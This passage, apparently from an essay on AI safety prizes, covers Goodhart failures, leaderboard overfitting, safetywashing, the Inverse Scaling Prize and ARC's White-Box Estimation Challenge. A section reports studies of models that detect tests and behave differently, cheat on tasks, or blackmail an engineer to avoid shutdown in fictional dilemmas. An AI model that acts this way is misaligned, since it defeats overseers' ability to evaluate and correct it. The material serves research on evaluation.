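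This is the closest evidence to the critics' claim because it concerns real researchers choosing what to work on over decades, but none of them were offered a prize. Published results caused the narrowing, and a contest that requires entrants to publish their code could cause it too. The team with the top score in the 2025 ARC Prize had extended the previous winner's system. That may have been the best available approach, or it may have been a good one that kept the team from looking for a better one.

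The genetics study could also identify in hindsight who had been searching in the wrong place, because scientists can eventually establish which gene causes a disease. If AI safety researchers have spent years on a middling idea, there may be no discovery like that of ABCA1 to reveal it.

### Who takes part

A prize that attracts enough newcomers could increase the total amount of conceptual research even if it draws some theorists away. The best historical evidence comes from the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for new farming technology between 1839 and 1939. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) found that these prizes greatly increased the number of entries and were followed by better patents in the same areas of technology.

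The result is more convincing because the society chose many of its topics by a fixed rotation. If it had always offered prizes for whatever was already fashionable, inventors might have produced the same patents without the prizes. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas also concluded that inventors moving from one kind of work to another could not explain the increase, which is evidence against the idea that prizes mostly redirect existing effort.

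Medals mattered more than money, which fits Austin's comment to Delaney that people overrate large prizes. This suggests that a small contest with a famous sponsor could have a large effect on a field, good or bad.

An inventor of a better plough could also sell it to farmers, so a medal was useful advertising even for someone who cared only about money. Few people would buy a partial solution to ELK. The farming prizes are a better guide to contests such as Gray Swan's Arena, where companies already pay for the skill being tested. The farming prizes were also for machines that people could put to work and compare, so we can't use them to predict how many people would enter a contest on a problem that nobody knows how to test.

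*Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), by Murray and colleagues, followed the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for very efficient cars. It found that defining the winning condition and running the contest were harder than economists' models suggested, and that entrants had reasons for taking part besides the cash. If success is hard to define even for an efficient car, sponsors have a strong reason to avoid problems like ELK.

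Rethink Priorities found that research on prizes seldom includes good estimates of how long entrants work. It also reported a suggestion that several $10 million contests might be better than one $100 million contest, since theorists, machine-learning researchers, mathematicians and philosophers are likely to respond to different problems. Splitting the money would reduce the bias toward small, measurable results only if some of the contests were for conceptual work.

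### What the critics would need to show

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that rewards make people cautious. Players of the lemonade game were boldest when paid for late results, and the software contest produced more novel entries when only one could win. A critic who says score prizes lead to small steps has to explain why they would work more like pay for performance than like these two schemes, for example because entrants can't risk failing early or because a halfway prize rewards whoever is ahead.

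The evidence on the direction of research is more favourable to the critics. A decent, visible option can keep people from looking for a better one, as happened in laboratory experiments and in genetics. For safety prizes to have the same effect, the rewards of the scored problem would have to be fairly easy to share, and conceptual work would have to be valuable enough to justify its low chance of success. The contest would also have to attract at least some people who would otherwise have done conceptual work.

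A sponsor could test that last condition. Before announcing a contest, it could randomly choose half the people on a list of safety researchers and send them personal invitations with an offer of free computing power. A year later, it could compare what the two halves had worked on. If 20% of researchers would do conceptual work without the invitation and 15% with it, the sponsor would need about 900 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is a lot for a small field. It would be much easier to ask entrants what they would have done instead, but their answers may be unreliable after three months spent competing on a leaderboard.

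## Do contest scores keep tracking safety once people compete on them?

Drawing people to a scored problem would do little harm if a higher score reliably meant a safer AI system. The worry, known as Goodhart's law, is that competition itself makes the score an unreliable measure of safety. This can happen for several reasons, and a hidden test set addresses only some of them.

### Four ways for a score to mislead

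Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four types of failure.

| Type | What happens | Example in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors | The winning model happened to get the questions it handles best |
| Extremal | The score and the goal go together over the usual range, but not at extreme values | Models that comply with fewer harmful requests are usually better, but the one with the lowest rate refuses nearly everything, including questions about first aid |
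| Causal | Someone changes a thing that went along with good results but didn't cause them | Good answers tend to be longer, so an entrant trains a model to write more |
| Adversarial | People whose aims differ from the sponsor's exploit the score | An entrant gets hold of the test answers and trains on them |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are often longer and better, but adding words doesn't make an answer more informative.

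Manheim and Garrabrant call one kind of adversarial failure a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Any prize can have this effect, because it gives people a reason to care about the score even if they don't care about the goal. Types of failure often occur together. For example, an entrant who pads answers to win money is exploiting a causal mistake in the score, which makes the failure adversarial as well as causal.

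### What a winning score is worth

The regressional type needs no dishonesty, and simple mathematics shows how large it can be. Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, and each entry's score is its true quality plus a random error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of σ. The best estimate of an entry's quality is then:

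expected quality = score ÷ (1 + σ²)

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the middle. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the winner can expect:

- Score: 3.24 × √(1 + σ²)
- Quality: 3.24 ÷ √(1 + σ²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Winning score | Winner's real quality | Where an entry of that quality would rank |
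|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1st |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | About 12th |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | About 75th |

Adding noise to a test raises the winning score but lowers the quality of the winning entry. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 1, half of the winning score is luck, and the same entry would average only 2.3 on new tests.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this type seems the easiest to handle, because a sponsor who knows how noisy the test is can correct for it. The correction shows how much of the winning score to believe, but it can't show which of two entries with equal scores was lucky. The sponsor needs a larger test for that. A model that truly complies with 2% of harmful requests will usually score between 1.1% and 2.9% on a test of 1,000 requests, and between 1.7% and 2.3% on a test of 10,000.

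Competition still helps in this example. With only ten entries and an error of 1, the winner's expected quality would be about 1.1 instead of 2.3. As the contest grows, the winner's quality rises, although its score also overstates that quality by more.

This depends on large errors being very rare, as they are on a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result can reverse if extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, so that among the top scores, a higher score tends to mean lower quality. For example, suppose a bug adds 20 points to five of the 1,000 entries, regardless of their quality. One of those five will win, and its expected quality is only about 0.8, so a single loophole can lower the winner's quality more than a lot of ordinary noise would.

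### Thousands of submissions on Kaggle

In a long contest, entrants can also fit their work to quirks of the test set by repeatedly making changes and keeping those that raise their leaderboard scores. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, guards against this by splitting each test set into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest, but they see their private scores, which decide the winner, only after it ends. If their work mostly fits quirks of the public part, their private scores should be clearly lower than their public ones.

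Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting. They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, the share of right answers. In most of these, the two scores differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Even in the most popular, which had more than 35,000 submissions, the public and private scores matched closely.

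Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, but their tests were flawed. One had only 90 public examples. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people, so an entrant could do well by learning patterns specific to those people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. By that standard, a list of 1,000 harmful requests is too short for a popular contest.

Some of the leading entries showed mild overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth were about one percentage point too high. An error of that size could change who wins, but it would hardly affect a sponsor's view of how good the methods were.

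*The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, suggests one reason repeated submissions often do so little harm. It proposes a leaderboard that updates an entrant's best score only after a clear improvement, so that entrants can't learn from tiny differences. Entrants on an ordinary leaderboard get much the same protection if they ignore small gains and check only whether a new version is well ahead of the old one.

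Similar evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers reused for years. When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs, the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order as before. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both results and describes them as deeply surprising.

These findings count against a simple version of Goodhart's law, in which any score becomes useless once enough people try to raise it. However, Kaggle's private examples usually come from the same source as its public ones, so the comparison can show that entrants really got better at labelling such examples, but not that this was the skill the sponsor needed.

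### Choosing which scores to publish

Chatbot Arena, which is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena, has weaker protection. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Companies care about their rank because the press and the industry follow it closely.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

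A company that tests many versions can also get a higher top rating through luck. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and each one's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, while a company that tests only one version gains nothing from luck on average.

Frequent testing also gave some companies more data on what visitors ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at pleasing these visitors, but it may not have improved as much for other users.

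Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but they also had data that outsiders lacked. They recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

The results from Kaggle and Chatbot Arena are compatible. Tens of thousands of attempts did little damage on Kaggle because it decided the result using data that nobody had received feedback on. On Chatbot Arena, a company could use the same votes to choose the best version of its model and to advertise it.

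### Safer models or just more capable ones

An entrant can also earn a higher score on a safety test honestly, without doing any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which was running SafeBench at the time.

The researchers took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into a single capability score. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as this score did. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and 0% would mean no relationship. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

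MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with the capability score, higher than the typical correlation between two capability tests. Its correlation with the amount of computing used in training was 79.8%. For Chatbot Arena, both correlations were about 62%.

A sponsor who based a score prize on MT-Bench would mostly be paying for bigger models. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such score gains as progress on safety. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and had trouble predicting which would not, so they want that correlation reported for every new benchmark.

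A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure something worthwhile, since more capable models may be better at doing what people ask. But AI companies already have commercial reasons to build more capable models, so a safety prize adds little by rewarding the same progress. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

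A sponsor can avoid much of this problem by giving every entrant the same model to improve. If entrants bring their own models, the sponsor could base the prize on how far a model's safety score exceeds the usual score for equally capable models. A large model that scores 74 when models like it usually score 70 would earn 4 points, and a small one that scores 60 instead of the usual 50 would earn 10. But entrants could then gain by making their models do badly on the capability tests, so the sponsor would have to guard against that.

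### The Inverse Scaling Prize

One safety contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, avoided this problem by asking for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It ran in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. Language models learn by predicting text, and the organisers suspected that getting better at prediction could make a model worse at some of the things people want from it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest and its results.

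| Prize | Amount | Offered | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second prize | $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third prize | $5,000 | Up to 10 | 11 |

Each entry included at least 300 test examples, an argument for why the task mattered and a graph showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. The first round drew 50 entries and produced four winners. Entrants then received reviews and further results, which they could use to improve their work for the second round. That round drew 49 entries and produced seven more winners.

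The organisers took several precautions against misleading scores. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by picking examples that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They also had people check the answers, because larger models would almost certainly do worse on true-or-false questions with the answers swapped. Reviewers considered how important and surprising each task was, as well as the graph of performance against model size.

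In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence with a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models more often correct the mistake instead of following the instruction. Another task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt includes examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, followed by a bad bet that happened to win. Small models do no better than chance, while many larger ones wrongly answer yes because the bet paid off.

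McKenzie and colleagues explain that no entry met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize. Many entries showed a clear trend but gave no convincing evidence that the failure would matter in the real world. The organisers therefore paid $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Had they judged entries on the trend alone, they might have paid $100,000 for a result of little practical importance.

Some of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with model size on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six and rose throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

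Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. A medium-sized model may have learned to judge a bet by its result, while a large one can work out the odds. In the GPT series, accuracy on the betting task fell with each model up to GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest.

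This is similar to an extremal failure. The trend held for the models in the contest, but the organisers also hoped to learn about future models. Testing on private models didn't reveal the reversals because the largest private model was only about half the size of the largest PaLM model.

Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. This happened on one winning task that tested prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should only process. Testing only the smaller models in a contest would have shown an encouraging trend.

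The contest shows that a prize for measurable results can add to researchers' understanding even when the results don't last. The organisers grouped the winning tasks under four possible causes, such as a tendency to repeat memorised text, and the reversals made clear how risky it is to extrapolate from small models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) later built on this work with tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

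### Training on cases like the test

The reversals appeared when new models arrived. A score can also be misleading about the model that was tested, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first took an approach that an ambitious contest entrant might take, generating thousands of situations resembling those in a test for misbehaviour and training Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

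They then trained the model on examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. With only 3 million words and word fragments of these examples, the model did about as well on the test as it had with 85 million of the earlier examples. It also did better on a separate, broader check of its behaviour.

A leaderboard based on the dilemmas would have ranked the two methods about equally. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had no such training.

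Nobody in this case had memorised the answers, so new dilemmas of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem. To find it, a sponsor would have needed a hidden test with different kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues still think this sort of training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. There the fault is the whole problem, whereas blackmail in a story was a sign of a broader one.

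### Models that recognise a test

A hidden test set keeps entrants from seeing the questions, but the model still receives them and may detect that they are a test. In 2023, McKenzie and colleagues mentioned that this could cause good behaviour to reverse as models improve, though nobody had yet observed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a later example of a model that detected tests, and it scored 0% for misbehaviour.

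The most advanced models of late 2026 seem to let the suspicion that they are being tested affect their choices more often than earlier models did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit conversations, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

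A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told that its task is part of a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a few days on this and calls the findings very tentative.

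In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose raised its score considerably, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

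In one episode of *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, a model guessed wrongly what its testers wanted. It noticed that a pouring task was a simulated test and considered that the right answer might be to refuse, but decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour, and poured. Across the benchmark, though, suspecting a test was more often associated with safer behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but it may have been more suspicious when the danger was obvious.

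Researchers can add remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or delete them, to see whether its answers change. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which these edits had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. A model can also recognise a test without writing it down. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

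The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that safety scores are always too high. But even if recognising the test makes no difference to scores on average, a contest can pick the wrong winner, because recognition affects some entries more than others. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time. One entrant halves this to 5%, and the improved model never recognises the test. Another entrant leaves the ordinary rate at 10%, but the training makes the model recognise 80% of test questions and behave perfectly on those. The second model scores 2% and wins. Its entrant may not have known this was happening and may simply have kept whatever lowered the score.

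### What a hidden test set can fix

| Problem | Would new hidden cases of the same kind help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The winner was lucky | Yes | More test cases |
| Entrants fitted their work to the public cases | Yes | Fewer or less precise leaderboard updates |
| Entrants published only their best private result | Yes, if each gets only one final score | Publishing every score |
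| The score mostly measures capability | No | Giving everyone the same model |
| The result doesn't hold for larger models | No | Repeating the test when larger models appear |
| Training fixed only cases like the test | No | Hidden tests of different kinds |
| The model recognises the test | No | Comparing test results with ordinary use |

Hidden cases work well against problems caused by seeing the test too often. They would expose entries fitted to the public cases, as happened in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. They can't completely remove luck, because the entry with the best hidden score is also likely to have been lucky. To find out how good the winner is, the sponsor has to test it again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

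Hidden tests of different kinds would catch more. Anthropic has used evaluations that Claude never saw to judge safety methods that Claude devised. But a prize sponsor has to tell entrants what counts as winning. It could say it will test honesty in several unfamiliar settings without naming them, but entrants would then find it harder to judge their chances, and losers might reasonably complain that the choice of settings decided the result.

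Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use is harder for most sponsors. OpenAI can check how its models behave with customers, but a contest entry usually has none. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with cases where it recognizes a test without saying so. A sponsor could require entrants to hand over the whole model, but its staff would then have to interpret the internals, so the result would no longer depend on the score alone.

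## A 2026 contest that paid for both scores and ideas

The Alignment Research Center wants to predict an AI system's behaviour from its internals, even in situations that no test would reproduce. In 2026 it turned a small part of this problem into the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest it ran with the competition platform AIcrowd. The contest offered prizes for scores and a contribution prize for the best idea, all on the same task, so readers can compare what people did for each.

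### Predicting behaviour without seeing it

Suppose an AI system would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion. Testers who try a million random inputs have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it happen. They could instead set a trap to provoke the behavior, but the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns that a highly intelligent system may not fall for it.

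In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the center's hope that researchers could work out from the learned algorithm itself how likely a catastrophe is, without having seen a single example, and then train the system to lower that estimate. This is difficult even for tiny networks, so in 2025 the center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its internals at least as accurately as someone could by running the network on random inputs. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), who set out this goal in *Competing with sampling*, credit the change with most of the center's progress that year.

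The contest used a multilayer perceptron, a very simple kind of network. In Phase 1 it had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The input was 256 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. Entrants received the weights and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer.

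The first layer is easy to estimate. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Its total follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing the negative totals with zero gives an average of 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 2.0. This estimate is mechanistic because it comes from the weights alone, without running the network. The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves and tend to rise and fall together. Small errors then build up over the remaining layers.

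The organisers' own method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of each layer's outputs to the next, covering how large they are, how they vary together and how lopsided they are. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the method beats sampling for wide networks. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and the organisers hoped entrants would improve it.

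Entrants could also simply run the network on as many random inputs as they could afford and take the average. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the scoring formula was essentially:

score = mean squared error × share of the computing budget used

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between an entrant's estimates and the reference answers, so lower is better. The organisers got the reference answers by sampling about 15,000 times more than the budget allowed. They also set a minimum for the second factor, so that an inaccurate method could not win by using very little compute.

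Under this formula, entrants needed a better method than plain sampling to move up the leaderboard, because sampling more inputs didn't improve the score. Halving the number of inputs would double the expected squared error but also halve the share of the budget used, so the score would stay the same.

### Why the networks were random

The networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and had no dangerous behaviour to find. Hilton compares the center's plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and trained networks are the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. The organisers think trained networks contain all the mess of random ones, with more structure on top. If even the random case was hopeless, they wanted to know early and give up.

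Trained networks would also have been harder to score fairly. Entrants who knew how the organisers had trained the networks could have trained thousands of similar ones and fitted a formula that predicts the average output from the weights. Someone might have won this way without learning how the networks work. At least two entrants said they would have liked a contest on trained networks, and one said it would be much more motivating.

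The need for a fair score therefore influenced which problem people worked on, as critics of scoreable prizes would expect. But the center had already chosen to start with random networks in its own research, so the contest didn't divert it from trained ones.

A more serious problem is that the score is a poor measure of the danger that motivated the contest. These averages depend mostly on frequent behaviour, which sampling measures well. Plain sampling could use about 65,000 inputs in Phase 1, which would give it only a 6% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. An entrant could therefore win by sampling more cleverly without getting any better at predicting rare events.

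The organisers accepted these limits because a clear target had become useful to them. They say in their announcement that it now looks possible to make progress on some of their core problems by hill-climbing, and that language models are rapidly improving at this kind of work. They had offered prizes before, including the one for ELK, but they describe those problems as either less central to their research or more useful for teaching. They could score entries in this contest only because of several years of earlier theoretical work.

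### Money for scores, ideas and bug reports

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed in 2026 | 17 June | 31 July | 17 October |
| Network | 8 layers of 256 neurons | 32 layers of 256 | 16 layers of 1,024 |
| Score prizes | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Contribution prize | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

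In both phases, four-fifths of this money was for scores. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) also offered community contribution prizes of $500 to $5,000 for reporting faults in the scoring software, giving useful feedback or publishing methods.

The contribution prize judges prefer mechanistic methods, according to Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026). They are less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful code optimisation, or indecipherable programs written by language models. A clever sampling method could still interest them if it relied on a new observation about the networks. Entrants had an extra week after each phase to finish a written explanation, and the organisers welcomed negative results.

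But the judges also look at the score. They expected to start with the explanations of the highest-scoring entries and choose the entry whose new mechanistic ideas had improved performance most. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) reports that the organisers said at a public meeting in July that they would review roughly the top ten entries, and possibly more. Starting with the top entries makes the judging manageable and gives the judges evidence that an idea works, but they may never see a promising method that still scores badly.

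The prize money also favoured scores. Suppose an entrant in Phase 2 thinks a sampling method has a 5% chance of winning the $50,000 first prize, which makes it worth $2,500 on average. A mechanistic method with no chance of a score prize would need a 12.5% chance of winning the contribution prize to be worth as much. An entrant who thought the judges would read only the top ten entries might reasonably put that method's chance much lower.

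### Sampling does better than expected

The best warm-up entries appeared to combine variants of cumulant propagation with trained networks that used its results as inputs. For Phase 1, the organisers made the network four times deeper. They knew their own method worked poorly on deep networks, and expected the change to favour people with new mechanistic ideas.

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The most detailed account of what people tried is *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). Its author, a security engineer who finished 133rd of 311 on the public leaderboard, wrote it with the help of a language model. It covers only what entrants chose to publish, but its main finding agrees with AIcrowd's.

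Some entrants used very sophisticated sampling. In these networks, doubling every input doubles every output, so entrants could account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread ones. This scored 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. Another team, SOX, reduced computation by concentrating on the neurons that were not almost always zero or almost always positive, since those two kinds are easier to handle.

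jamesrahenry's updated census of 18 August gives scores for these and later entries. They come from the public leaderboard, so they didn't decide any prizes.

| Entry | Method | Score, in hundred-millionths |
|---|---|---|
| ednacob, in first place | Not published | 1.8 |
| Team Puffi, first entry | Evenly spread directions, corrected with formulas | 9.1 |
| pranay212 | Evenly spread directions and SOX's way of saving computing | 12.3 |
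| SOX | Sampling that concentrates on uncertain neurons | 15.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Evenly spread directions | 15.5 |
| Organisers' comparison | Plain random sampling | 64.7 |
| Team Puffi, second entry | Formulas only | 165 |
| keenanpepper | A trained model that does no sampling | 195 |

Team Puffi's two entries show how poorly the score could reflect the organisers' interests. The second entry changed how cumulant propagation summarises each layer. In the team's own tests, this cut the error of a standard version of the organisers' method by 77%, the kind of improvement the organisers had asked for. The entry still scored 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry. A score of 14.4 earned only 40th place, so judges working down from the top would have had to review many other entries first.

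Other useful work also scored poorly. An entrant called trim_qewas replaced parts of a working method with their true values to see how much each part could contribute at most. With the true averages and the true relationships between neurons at every layer, the standard formula would have scored about 5.5, better than any published entry in the table, but no entrant can know those values. The test showed which improvements were worth pursuing and ruled out many others, but trim_qewas's own entry scored a poor 18.6.

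Hill-climbing also produced results that nobody has explained. Two entrants independently found that multiplying a formula's answers by about 0.992 made them more accurate, and one measured a threefold reduction in error. An entrant could use the number immediately to improve a score, but the organisers would learn much more from an explanation of why it works.

The competition on scores did lead to some mathematics. Kellen Heraty, another entrant, proved that in an idealised version of the networks, no other fixed set of 66,048 directions with positive weights could do more than about 0.02% better than the one people were using, so entrants had little reason to keep looking for a better set of that kind. The result concerns sampling, though, and at the July meeting the organisers had called new sampling methods less interesting for their research.

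They had also said that cumulant propagation would probably win in the long run. Phase 1 showed that improving the mechanistic methods was harder than improving sampling, at least for a network this deep and narrow. It doesn't refute their prediction, because six weeks of competition can't show what the best possible method is.

### What the leaders kept to themselves

jamesrahenry concluded that "score prizes reward silence", while contribution prizes reward publishing. One entrant had looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores, nearly all of them without a public explanation. Many of these were probably repeated attempts by the same people, so the count exaggerates how many were silent. By 18 August, jamesrahenry, in *predicting a network without running*, counted twenty participants who had published their findings, including quite a number near the top.

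The person in first place had still published nothing. Their score was almost five times better than Team Puffi's, and better than Heraty's result would allow for any fixed set of directions with the same number of points and positive weights. They may have found the most valuable idea in the contest, and if so, other entrants could not build on it in Phase 2.

Entrants could email their explanations privately, so the lack of public explanations doesn't prove that the organisers received none. Winners must release their code under an open-source licence or give up the prize, but this rule takes effect only after the results. An entrant leading in July had good reason to keep quiet until October, when twice as much money was available for a very similar task.

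Publishing did help people make progress. pranay212 openly combined SOX's method with evenly spread directions and scored better than SOX had. keenanpepper published data on 500,000 random networks, which several others used, although keenanpepper's own entry scored three times worse than plain sampling. The community prizes could encourage this kind of sharing, as the Vesuvius Challenge's interim prizes did. In August, the contest's organisers had not yet said who would receive the community prizes.

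It is hard to tell how much the $10,000 contribution prize influenced people. jamesrahenry found the forum fairly quiet during the warm-up, which had no cash prizes, and much busier near the end of Phase 1. Some entrants said they were writing for the contribution prize. But people also had more results to report by then, and jamesrahenry thought many simply enjoyed sharing them.

*Public #16 → #40 despite a better score* (konstantin_baltsat, 2026), one of the write-ups for the prize, describes an entry that improved by about 3% but dropped 24 places as others moved ahead. The improvement came from doing exactly the same calculation with fewer operations. The write-up also covers about 200 ideas that didn't work, which a score prize doesn't reward.

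### Entries fitted to the public cases

Throughout Phase 1, the leaderboard showed results on the same 50 networks. Teams could submit up to 50 times a day, and jamesrahenry reports that some clearly used hundreds of submissions to learn the peculiarities of those networks. The networks were also unusually easy. One entrant estimated that only about one random selection in 500 would have been as easy, so even the scores of teams that didn't exploit the leaderboard this way may have been too good.

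marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, asked whether such fitting was allowed. marius_binner had noticed an entry that used exactly the same amount of computing on every hidden network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. AIcrowd replied that it ran every submission on 50 hidden networks as well, partly to detect this. The public scores would not count toward the prizes. After each phase, the organisers would run up to two entries per team on completely new networks and award the score prizes on those results alone.

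In August the organisers removed the top two entries from the leaderboard. One had scored nearly 200 times better than the entry that then took first place. Other entrants had already argued that no known method could explain such accuracy. According to jamesrahenry, the organisers gave no technical explanation for the removal.

New networks solve only part of the problem, because the score also depended on a program that counted how much computing each entry used. One participant found that the program didn't count the additions in one operation, which roughly doubled the available computing budget. The participant reported the fault and declared the resulting score invalid. Someone who used the fault without reporting it would have had the same advantage on new networks.

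In Phase 1, entrants could use software other than the counting program as long as the time it took counted against them. For Phase 2, the organisers required all calculations to go through the counting program, with at most 0.4 seconds per network allowed for organising the work. AIcrowd combined automatic checks with human review and cut the limit on submissions from 50 to 10 a day. These changes made the score harder to exploit but did not make it a better measure of rare dangerous behaviour.

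### A different network for Phase 2

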